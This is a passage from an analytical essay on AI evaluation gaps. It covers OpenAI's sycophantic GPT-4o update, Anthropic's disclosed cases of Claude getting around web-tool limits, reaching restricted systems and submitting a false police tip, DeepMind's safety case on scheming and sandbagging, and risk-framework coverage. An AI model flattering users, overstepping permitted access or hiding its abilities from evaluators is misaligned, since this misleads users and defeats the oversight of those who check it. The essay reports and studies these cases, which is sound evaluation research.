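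In a hypothetical example, a user shows the chatbot a bad business plan. The main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal based on users' ratings scores the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. Which answer gets the higher total depends on how much weight users' ratings get.

| Weight on users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
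| 15% | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 45% | 0.62 | 0.68 |

If three changes each add 15 points to the weight on users' ratings, the frank answer still scores higher when engineers test any one or two of them, but the flattering answer scores higher when all three are combined. OpenAI's real changes were of different kinds, so their effects may not have added up this neatly.

User ratings may be especially likely to encourage flattery because ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own prompts. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer.

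### What the release review measured

OpenAI put candidate models through four kinds of check before releasing them.

| Check | What it measured | Result in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff who spent a long time talking to it | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
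| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, preferences between answers, and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. OpenAI reserved some of its most demanding checks, such as tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, for potentially more powerful models. It expected this update to be "fairly subtle".

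Most of the safety tests concerned users who wanted to do harm, so the tests were unlikely to expose a model that did harm by agreeing with well-meaning people. OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination, in which a model makes things up, but it used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, including emotional reliance on the chatbot. None of this work had become part of the release process, so nobody had to report before a launch how much the model flattered people. OpenAI had not specifically told its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more worried about the model's tone and style.

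OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' "subjective flags" were enough to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the fault was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

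OpenAI found that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user reports, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed someone's decision to stop taking medication. These reports show that the fault could be dangerous, but not how often it caused harm.

### Why a vague concern loses to a number

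In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule its testers. Lambert finds the mistake easy to understand, because AI researchers spend their careers trying to raise scores and so trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. Having so many scores can also lead them to believe that nothing important is missing.

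A score lets people compare a new model with the old one. People can't measure "slightly off" or compare it with a passing score, and it doesn't show what to fix. Roger Boisjoly faced a similar problem at Thiokol when someone asked him to quantify the danger of cold seals. At both Thiokol and OpenAI, the people with doubts had to justify a delay.

OpenAI gave the good scores too much weight. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of candidate updates are badly sycophantic. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of these and 15% of the others, while users like 90% of these and 70% of the others. The example assumes that testers and users react independently.

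Before any checks, the odds that an update is sycophantic are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. The testers' unease multiplies the odds by four (60 / 15), which raises the probability to 31%. Users' approval multiplies the odds by another 9/7, which raises it to 36%. With these figures, users' approval slightly strengthens the testers' warning, although OpenAI treated it as a reason to dismiss that warning.

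The result depends heavily on how often testers are uneasy about good updates, which OpenAI did not report. Lambert writes that models often seem odd and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. If testers doubt most updates, their doubts are little help in judging any one of them, and a company that held back every update its testers doubted would release almost nothing. OpenAI would need to count the warnings that proved wrong as well as those that proved right, just as NASA needed to count the flights without damage.

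OpenAI could also have tried to measure the concern. Testers who thought the model was off could have written a few dozen prompts that brought out what bothered them, and colleagues could have compared the old and new models' answers without knowing which was which. This might have failed, since the testers hadn't all identified flattery as the problem, but it would have given them more definite evidence to bring to the launch decision.

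### Why users' approval was a poor measure

OpenAI trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used them to help judge whether the new model was better. High ratings were good evidence that the model had learned to please people, but they didn't reliably show how it did so, because users may give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer as readily as to a useful one.

The timing of the feedback made this worse. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had concentrated on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone the chatbot encourages to leave a job may be delighted with the answer that evening but regret leaving months later, after any trial has ended. A user who doesn't realize they are wrong about a fact also has no reason to rate the chatbot lower for agreeing.

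Averages can also hide a serious fault in a small share of conversations. Lambert suggests that the new version may have been a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. Suppose that 2% of conversations concern a personal crisis, and that the update lowers approval from 80% to 40% in these but raises it from 80% to 85% in the others. Overall approval still rises, to 84.1%. The real trial may have been even less informative, because people in a crisis may like being told that they are right.

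Companies still have good reasons to ask users for feedback, though complaints were more informative than approval in this case. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users' feedback helped reveal the fault within two days of the full release.

### Measuring sycophancy

The Model Spec already contained the basis for a test, since it says that the factual content of an answer should not change with how the user phrases the question. A tester can put each question to the model twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the model abandons a correct answer.

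Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 neutral questions right, but only 144 of those 180 when users attach a wrong opinion. Its accuracy on neutral questions is 90%, and it gives in to the user on 20% (36 / 180) of the questions it had answered correctly. A test with only the neutral questions would measure the model's accuracy but not how often it gives in.

OpenAI could have used existing tests. Georgetown Law lists two public collections of sycophancy tests, one from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. It also describes a 2023 Anthropic study that used 266 common misconceptions. In that study, programs trained to predict which answers people prefer often favoured a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one. Two years before the update, then, researchers had measured the problem and found it in the kind of signal that companies use for training.

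But a test of factual agreement would have covered only part of what went wrong in April. Testers can't use an answer key to grade how a chatbot responds to someone who is furious with a relative. They could instead describe the same quarrel from each side and see whether the model tells both people that they are right. Even that wouldn't reveal emotional reliance, which may develop over weeks. A good test also needs cases where the user is right, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by contradicting everyone.

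After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or testers' judgment. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and to publish the known limitations of each update. It also promised more safety work on personal advice, which people were seeking from ChatGPT much more than a year earlier.

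OpenAI's promise to act on testers' judgment may be more useful than the new tests. A sycophancy test can catch a repeat of April's fault, but the next fault may be something nobody has thought to measure. The promise is also easier to break, though, because outsiders cannot see which doubts testers raised or whether OpenAI acted on them.

Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only broad summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It described sycophancy as an industry-wide problem that had continued after the withdrawal, and warned that subtler flattery would be harder to detect. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on tests that somebody built. A better sycophancy score is therefore evidence about the kinds of flattery in the test,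 and cannot alone show that a later model is no longer sycophantic.

### Commercial pressure

Four former US government technologists wrote the Georgetown brief, and they give commercial motives more weight. People enjoy being agreed with, so a company that wants users has a reason to make a model that agrees with them. OpenAI dissolved one of its safety teams in May 2024, and nearly half of the company's researchers working on advanced AI safety reportedly left in the following months. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. That month the company also removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before a release.

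These facts suggest the company was in a hurry, but they don't establish that haste decided this launch. Cost probably doesn't explain the lack of a sycophancy test, since a basic one needs only a few hundred questions. The removal of "mass manipulation" is more revealing because it shows the company narrowing its own questions. If it did so for commercial reasons, the missing question and the commercial pressure are parts of the same explanation.

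Lambert thinks ChatGPT became flattering because of a simple error in training and evaluation, though he says a surprising number of respected people in AI believed that OpenAI did it on purpose and withdrew the update only because of the reaction. He points out that heavy use costs OpenAI money, and says that leading people who train models' behaviour at several companies gave him the impression that keeping users hooked was not "remotely on their radar". He accepts that pressure to retain users is growing.

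Lambert's contacts have an interest in presenting their work this way. But even if he is right about their intentions, commercial pressure could have affected the result through the measures they used. OpenAI's trials recorded usage as well as approval, so a model that kept people talking could do well without anyone at the company intending to build one.

OpenAI's account contains the best evidence for the commercial explanation. The company had tests for deception and hallucination but mostly did not let them stop a launch, and a bad sycophancy score might not have stopped this one either. But OpenAI had to withdraw the update to a flagship product within days and publish two explanations, so even a company interested only in its reputation and revenue would have wanted to know about the fault in advance. The missing test probably explains why the warning stayed vague, and the company's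 eagerness to give users what they liked helps explain why it launched the update anyway.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later discovered faults that its test scores had not revealed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes how Claude, acting on real websites, had exploited software flaws, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

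Most of the cases came from tests of how well a model can find information on the live internet. Park's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, names several of these tests, including BrowseComp, in which a model searches for obscure facts, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Both are scored on correct answers, so a model that gets the answer by working around a restriction earns the same mark as one that gets it properly, and a higher mark than one that stops at the restriction. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it could not complete the task as given.

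Anthropic runs each task hundreds or thousands of times, because a model performs it slightly differently every time. If Claude breaks a rule in one run out of 1,000, that run can change the average score by at most 0.1 percentage points. More runs make rare behaviour more likely to appear, but somebody still has to look for it in the records.

More serious incidents led Anthropic to start searching. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the search then grew, and Park describes its last stage.

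| Search | Records | What Anthropic was looking for | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | About 141,000, from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet | Unauthorised access | Three incidents |
| August | A set that the first search had missed | Unauthorised access | A fourth incident, from January |
| By 9 September | About 481 million, including many other kinds of test | Incidents at least as serious | The same four |
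| Later | Tests with deliberate internet access, among others | Milder unintended actions | The cases it reported in October |

Anthropic discovered the missing set in August only because it was assembling records to share with METR, the outside evaluator. The September search was very large but also limited, because it relied on a first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. That scan flagged 9.2 million records, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search would have missed any relevant records in the other 98%.

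The milder cases emerged after Anthropic began looking for them. Its commercial interests had presumably changed little since the summer, so this is fairly good evidence that the scope of a search affects what a company notices. The comparison is imperfect because publicity about the earlier incidents had given Anthropic a stronger reason to search thoroughly.

One of these cases took more than two months to surface. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting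 forms. Whoever wrote the list had thought about harmful actions in some detail, which may have made the omission harder to notice.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The order of the searches may explain most of it. Anthropic began by searching cybersecurity tests for break-ins, and the false tip was neither a break-in nor from a cybersecurity test. If the September search included the record, the search may have skipped it as too mild. Anthropic attributes the last few days of the delay to a technical review.

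The police were unlikely to raise the alarm themselves. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's records showed the tip marked as spam and that nobody forwarded it to the police. This kept false information out of the investigation, but it also meant that no detective questioned where the tip had come from.

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked every case in the report in testing, which is useful, although Anthropic had already found those faults. Park reports that, in Anthropic's view, clearer instructions about permitted actions might have prevented some of the cases, but that people give models vague tasks every day. Testing offline protects other people's websites, but web searches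 are hard to simulate realistically, so Anthropic may see less of this behaviour before it releases a model.

Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight lab Transluce, found it encouraging that Anthropic had disclosed the cases voluntarily, but said they showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". Anthropic chose which records to search and decided how serious each case was. An outsider could check those decisions only with access to the records, including those Anthropic's first scan had set aside.

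## DeepMind's safety case: what outside reviewers asked

Outsiders could not see Anthropic's records, but they could examine the safety case for the Gemini 2.5 Pro model that Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in May 2025. It addressed scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, and included the argument, the tests and a list of weaknesses the researchers had found themselves. Six outside reviewers published a long critique in April 2026, and many of their objections were about what the case covered.

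### The argument

A misaligned model is one whose goals conflict with its developer's. DeepMind did not try to show that Gemini was aligned, which would have been harder. It used an inability argument, which Buhl and colleagues describe as a claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. In outline, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
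2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and "top human-level" stealth means doing so as well as the most skilled people. A model has situational awareness if it knows facts about itself and its surroundings, can use them to achieve goals, and seeks out more of them. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names the three kinds of harm DeepMind considered: sabotage of code, of research and of people's decisions.

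The logic is sound, because if harm requires two abilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it. The premises are harder to establish. DeepMind based the first, that harm requires both abilities, partly on a comparison with its employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would have to be equally skilled to succeed. For the second, that the model lacks these abilities, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that the model was not skilled enough at them.

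The argument looks robust because it only requires the model to lack one of two abilities, stealth or awareness. If the stealth tests and the awareness tests each had an independent 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that both were misleading would be only 1%. But a model that was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, could fail both sets of tests. A 5% chance of that would raise the chance that both sets mislead to about 6%.

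DeepMind listed sandbagging as a limitation but did not rule it out. A model that underperformed to look harmless would already have some of the awareness the tests were meant to detect. Anyone who trusts the results therefore assumes part of what the tests were supposed to show, much as the Nimrod's engineers did.

### The review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months, with each reviewer spending about one day a week on it for three months. The team had experience in safety engineering, machine learning, AI testing and governance, though some members had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. To counter confirmation bias, the reviewers set out to show that the model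 was *not* safe to deploy.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, drew a model of the system, and worked out how the system could cause severe harm. They looked for evidence against DeepMind's premises and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the conclusion is unjustified.

Many of the problems were already in the reviewers' pooled notes from their first reading. When they returned to those notes at the end, they found a few significant doubts that nobody had developed. One was that DeepMind had tested whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. The reviewers said they had lacked the time to develop these doubts, but a structured method may also draw attention away from doubts that fit none of its steps.

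### What the case left undefined

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, it had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The destruction of humanity would count, but a fatal self-driving car crash would not. The reviewers needed something more precise, so they set their own threshold after consulting New York's RAISE Act and British government security guidance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes another threshold from an influential framework by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, and Buhl and colleagues give yet another.

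| Source | Deaths | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | More than 50, including severe injuries | More than $1 billion |
| DeepMind's reviewers | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| Clymer and colleagues | Thousands | Billions of dollars |
| Buhl and colleagues | Tens of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

An accident that killed 300 people would count under the first two definitions but not the last two. If a developer claimed that its model cannot cause severe harm, a reader could not tell whether the claim covered such an accident.

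The reviewers also could not tell which system DeepMind's safety case covered. Companies rarely use a language model by itself. The reviewers described a realistic system with 11 components, including memory, tools, access rules, monitoring and the people who approve the work. DeepMind had tested only the language model. This is like testing the medicines chatbot with its search tool switched off. A model that cannot work out on its own where it is running may learn this from its instructions or from notes that an earlier session left in memory. A model that is bad at hiding a harmful plan may still be part of a system that splits its work into steps that each look innocent.

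DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. DeepMind did not say which teams would use the model, what they would let it do or who would check its work. The last omission is a particular problem because the first premise depends on ordinary oversight being able to catch anyone but a top human-level deceiver.

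The safety case did not cover some harms. DeepMind's framework for severe risks had three categories at the time: misuse by people, the automation of AI research, and misalignment. The reviewers pointed out that a person might misuse a model that was also scheming, which combines two of these categories. DeepMind had written elsewhere about mistakes and about harm from several AI systems interacting, but its framework included neither.

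In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding assistant wide access to a cloud service. The assistant changes some settings, the automatic checks pass, and a colleague approves the change without seeing the danger. When traffic rises, the service fails and takes down airlines, payment companies and hospitals. The assistant would need coding ability but not stealth or situational awareness, so this could happen even if DeepMind's tests were completely accurate.

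DeepMind's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming, although DeepMind could fairly reply that its case was about scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately chosen the broad wording because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

### Two accidents without concealment

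The reviewers challenged the first premise with two well-known software failures. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more, although the article they cite has "up to £2.3bn" in its headline. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and caused losses of over $460 million. In both cases, people with access to an important system made a harmful change that ordinary checks failed to stop, without anyone needing to conceal anything.

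Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's failure met their definition, and it refutes part of DeepMind's argument as written. DeepMind's diagram includes the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", but CrowdStrike's staff caused it while presumably working under normal oversight.

DeepMind probably meant people who are trying to do damage without being caught. The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, so on this reading it doesn't contradict the premise. It shows only that the safety case's argument covers less than its main claim. This reading fits the reviewers' first recommendation, which was that DeepMind should either mention scheming in the main claim or add arguments about the other ways a model could cause harm.

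Still, the accident gives some reason to doubt even the narrower premise. If a careless change can get past the checks, a deliberate one that looks careless might too. If reviewers catch 99% of harmful changes, a person who tries once has a 1% chance of success, but a model that submits 200 such changes has an 87% chance of getting at least one through, provided reviewers treat the ones they catch as ordinary mistakes. DeepMind itself had written that AI agents may have more opportunities than people and so need less stealth.

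The reviewers mention a better example only in an appendix. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after one of its traders concealed unauthorised trades. He was deliberately evading oversight, and the loss was far above $1 billion. It is hard to say whether he had "top human-level" stealth, because DeepMind did not precisely define that term either.

DeepMind had labelled its evidence on human oversight "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. DeepMind had therefore not yet given much reason to believe the narrower premise, though it may well be true.

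### How to search for defeaters

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt some step of a safety case. Suppose the developer of the medicines chatbot claims that the chatbot reliably warns Polish users about dangerous combinations, and cites its answers to 100 test questions. A pharmacist's log of missed warnings would contradict the claim directly. If the people who graded the answers could not read Polish well, the evidence would be unreliable. If the developer had translated the questions from an English textbook, the results might be accurate but weak evidence of how the chatbot answers real patients.

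Barrett had earlier worked with another team on a longer example, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025). A hypothetical developer claims that it can detect a new kind of AI-assisted cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. Its evidence for the last step is a successful test of the emergency procedure.

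That evidence is good only if people would behave the same way in a real emergency. A challenger finds signs that they would not follow the procedure under pressure, perhaps because a shutdown is expensive. Until someone resolves this doubt, the one-day claim has no support. The seven-day claim depends on the one-day claim, and the main claim, that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, depends on the seven-day claim, so both lose their support too.

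The developer might refute the doubt with an unannounced drill in which managers shut the system down in time. If the doubt is justified, the developer has to change the system or the argument, for instance by making the shutdown automatic. A minor doubt can remain if someone assesses the risk and explicitly accepts it.

Barrett and Fox's team also offer a checklist for finding defeaters, which covers faulty logic, uncertainty about the future, interactions with other systems, and bias. Some entries require real work. For example, a team might counter the tendency to think only of familiar dangers by adding a threat that nobody in the literature is discussing. But others are too easy to tick, including one that a team can complete by acknowledging that some risks are inherently unpredictable, without finding any risks.

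Two reviewers each examined one branch of DeepMind's argument and then criticised each other's work. They published 20 defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. Those ten included the possibilities that companies will supervise AI less strictly than they supervise people, and that the tests were too hard or too specific. Five of the ten new defeaters concern information or abilities that the model could get from the software, memory, tools and access around it. DeepMind's researchers had been frank about the weaknesses of their tests but paid less attention to the surrounding system, which they had not described. The reviewers may have been especially likely to notice these problems because their method included drawing the whole system.

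In a less productive exercise, two reviewers tried to work out how strongly the test results supported DeepMind's claims. They compared how likely a result would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a model without situational awareness fails a given test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 50% of the time because the test is narrow. Each failure is then 1.9 times as likely if the model lacks awareness. If a model fails eleven independent tests, the combined ratio is 1.9¹¹, or about 1,165. But the reviewers judged that nine of DeepMind's eleven awareness tests were variations on one task, which left about three distinct tests. With three tests, the combined ratio in this example is about 7.

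Because so much depended on judgments like this, the reviewers published verbal ratings instead of numbers. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on these particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. They thought the discussion was worthwhile but called its outputs "not directly useful". Barrett's earlier team had also struggled with numbers. To be 95% confident in their seven-day claim, they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components.

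The reviewers also spent time reconstructing analyses that DeepMind may already have had, such as the ways the model could cause harm. If they had been in closer contact with the company, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. But doing this work themselves helped them understand the system and kept them from simply adopting DeepMind's view of the risks.

Doubts can be poorly recorded as well as missed. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers document these doubts, called defeaters, inconsistently. They propose a standard card, based partly on the model card, with fields for what the doubt is, who raised it and when, why it matters, where it applies and how to resolve it. Such cards could have preserved the doubts that DeepMind's reviewers noted at the start and never developed. Gohar and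 colleagues have tried the cards in two case studies but have not yet tested them with users, who may leave fields blank, as developers do on model cards.

### Judging only the finished model

Most of the reviewers' objections would still apply if DeepMind's case had been about an aircraft or a reactor. Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, object more broadly that AI safety cases mostly concern whether a finished model is safe to release. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Engineers do test engines against bird strikes, but this is one step among many.

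For an AI model, the earlier decisions include whether to remove information about weapons from the training data. A company might also have to choose between a design that performs better and one whose reasoning is easier to follow. If reviewers consider only the finished model, they may never learn that the company had a safer option.

Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what a company already wants to do. They also think AI researchers consider too narrow a range of hazards. Sycophancy can cause psychological harm, but a safety case that covers only catastrophes leaves it out. A convincing safety case like DeepMind's would not have stopped OpenAI's sycophantic update, because the harm didn't depend on the model being stealthy or having a plan. However, the York researchers' own sample argument also has the goal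 of avoiding "catastrophic impact" and covers only two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction.

If tests showed conclusively that a model couldn't do harm, an inability argument wouldn't need evidence about the model's history. But DeepMind's reviewers found that the tests gave only weak support for the claims that matter, so evidence about development could help. It could show, for example, whether training had rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes. This evidence would probably be weaker than it is in aviation, because engineers can calculate how a wing will bend far better than AI developers can predict what a model will learn.

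AI researchers have paid some attention to development. Buhl and colleagues suggest that safety cases could inform decisions such as whether to begin a training run, although their main example is release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the existing work provides a valuable way to think about deployment risks.

### A research sketch or a reason to release

DeepMind's strongest defence is that the case was early research. In November 2025, Google described its work on stealth and situational awareness as "nascent" and had not yet tied the tests to explicit criteria for accepting risk. Buhl and colleagues also say their own sample safety case is an illustration and might not be sufficient for a real system. Researchers trying out a new kind of argument can reasonably leave out the hazard logs and failure calculations that a nuclear regulator would expect.

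This defence works less well for the case's unclear purpose. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the safety case, so readers could easily take it as a reason the model was safe to release. The reviewers could not determine whether it had played any part in the release decision. They judged it by the standards for such a decision, which may have been stricter than DeepMind intended. They wrote that the gaps reflected the state of the field rather than failings unique to the company. DeepMind could have prevented the confusion by stating in a sentence what the case was for.

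The review also came too late to affect the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months, and one round of review took three months. By the time the reviewers published, 11 months after the safety case, Google had reported on Gemini 3 Pro, which solved three of the 11 awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. DeepMind also has commercial reasons to keep improving some of the abilities its argument depends on. A model that understands its surroundings and plans well is more useful to customers, but it may also be better at scheming.

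A version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) published ten days before the date on the review addresses some of the same problems. It adds a level of stealth and situational awareness that Google will track. If a model reaches that level, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it or putting it to high-risk internal use. It can do so partly by showing that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies, a point the reviewers noted at the start but did not pursue. Google also now distinguishes "significant" harm from "severe" harm. But it promises safety cases only for models that reach its higher, "critical" levels, and the new level is not one of them. The review may have influenced these changes, since DeepMind had the chance to comment on a draft, but the company could equally have planned them already.

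Outsiders could examine the argument in this detail only because DeepMind had published it. The reviewers praised DeepMind for releasing its tests and being unusually open about the weaknesses of its case. They also worried that public criticism might discourage other developers from sharing their own safety cases, since developers that publish nothing avoid objections like the 20 raised here. They recommended that a company with good reason to keep evidence secret still disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

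## Comparing frameworks: which AI risks they cover

DeepMind's outside reviewers looked for what was missing from one safety case. Other researchers have done the same for collections of laws, company policies and academic papers, by drawing up a master list of AI risks and counting how many each document covers. They found some large gaps. But a count shows only whether a document addresses a risk, and it depends on who drew up the list and which documents they chose.

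### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Initiative maintains a large public list of this kind. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built it. Searches and expert recommendations produced 17,288 records. The team screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned which papers were likely to be relevant, and stopped when the software predicted that few of the rest would be. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, each with its own general classification of AI risks.

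They then copied out the risks in these frameworks and tried to sort them into an existing taxonomy, repeatedly revising it until the relevant risks fit. This produced two schemes. The first sorts risks by cause: whether a person or an AI system brings about the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release. The second sorts them by type of harm into seven domains, such as misinformation, and divides these into subdomains. Later studies use the second scheme for counting.

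FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reported that the first release had more than 700 risks in 23 subdomains. The team has since added frameworks that experts recommended.

| | 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | 43 | 74 |
| Risks copied out | Over 700 | 1,725 |
| Subdomains | 23 | 24 |
| Average coverage | 34% | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Best coverage | 70% | 20 of 24 (83%) |
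| Frameworks covering AI welfare | 2% | 3% |
| Frameworks covering multi-agent risks | No such category | 7% |

In 2024, 76% of frameworks covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, more than any other domain, while only 44% covered misinformation. In the 2026 version, more than 75% cover AI system safety, and more than 75% cover socioeconomic and environmental harm. More of the risks in the frameworks concern what happens after release (62%) than before it (13%), which is close to the York researchers' complaint about safety cases.

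An auditor who used an average framework as a template would get no prompt to consider 16 of the 24 subdomains, and the experiments with incomplete fault trees suggest that the auditor might not notice the omissions. These omissions don't make the framework a bad one. Some authors may have concentrated on the risks they thought most serious, and the repository contains no information on how likely or severe any risk is.

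Slattery and colleagues did not have two people independently extract and sort every risk, and they have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. They also left out frameworks limited to one kind of risk or one industry. The 7% for multi-agent risks is therefore a share of general frameworks only, and researchers may have written a good deal about them elsewhere.

### A thousand laws and proposals

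The MIT group then used its taxonomy to examine what governments have written. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), a pilot with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classified more than 950 documents. CSET keeps AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts about AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's current map covers about 1,000 documents and is based on a snapshot of the archive from 23 March 2026.

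Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, scores each document from 1 to 3 on every risk. A 1 means no mention, a 2 means a brief mention without specific measures, and a 3 means the document clearly describes measures against the risk, usually in a paragraph or more. The researchers chose this model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

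In the current map, the most widely covered risks are attacks on AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work, the concentration of power and environmental harm. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed counts for 684 American federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026.

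| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that score 3 | Share of mentions that score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws and attacks | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 | 40% |
| Unreliable performance | 261 | 71 | 27% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 | 45% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5% |
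| Devaluation of human work | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| AI welfare | 0 | 0 | – |

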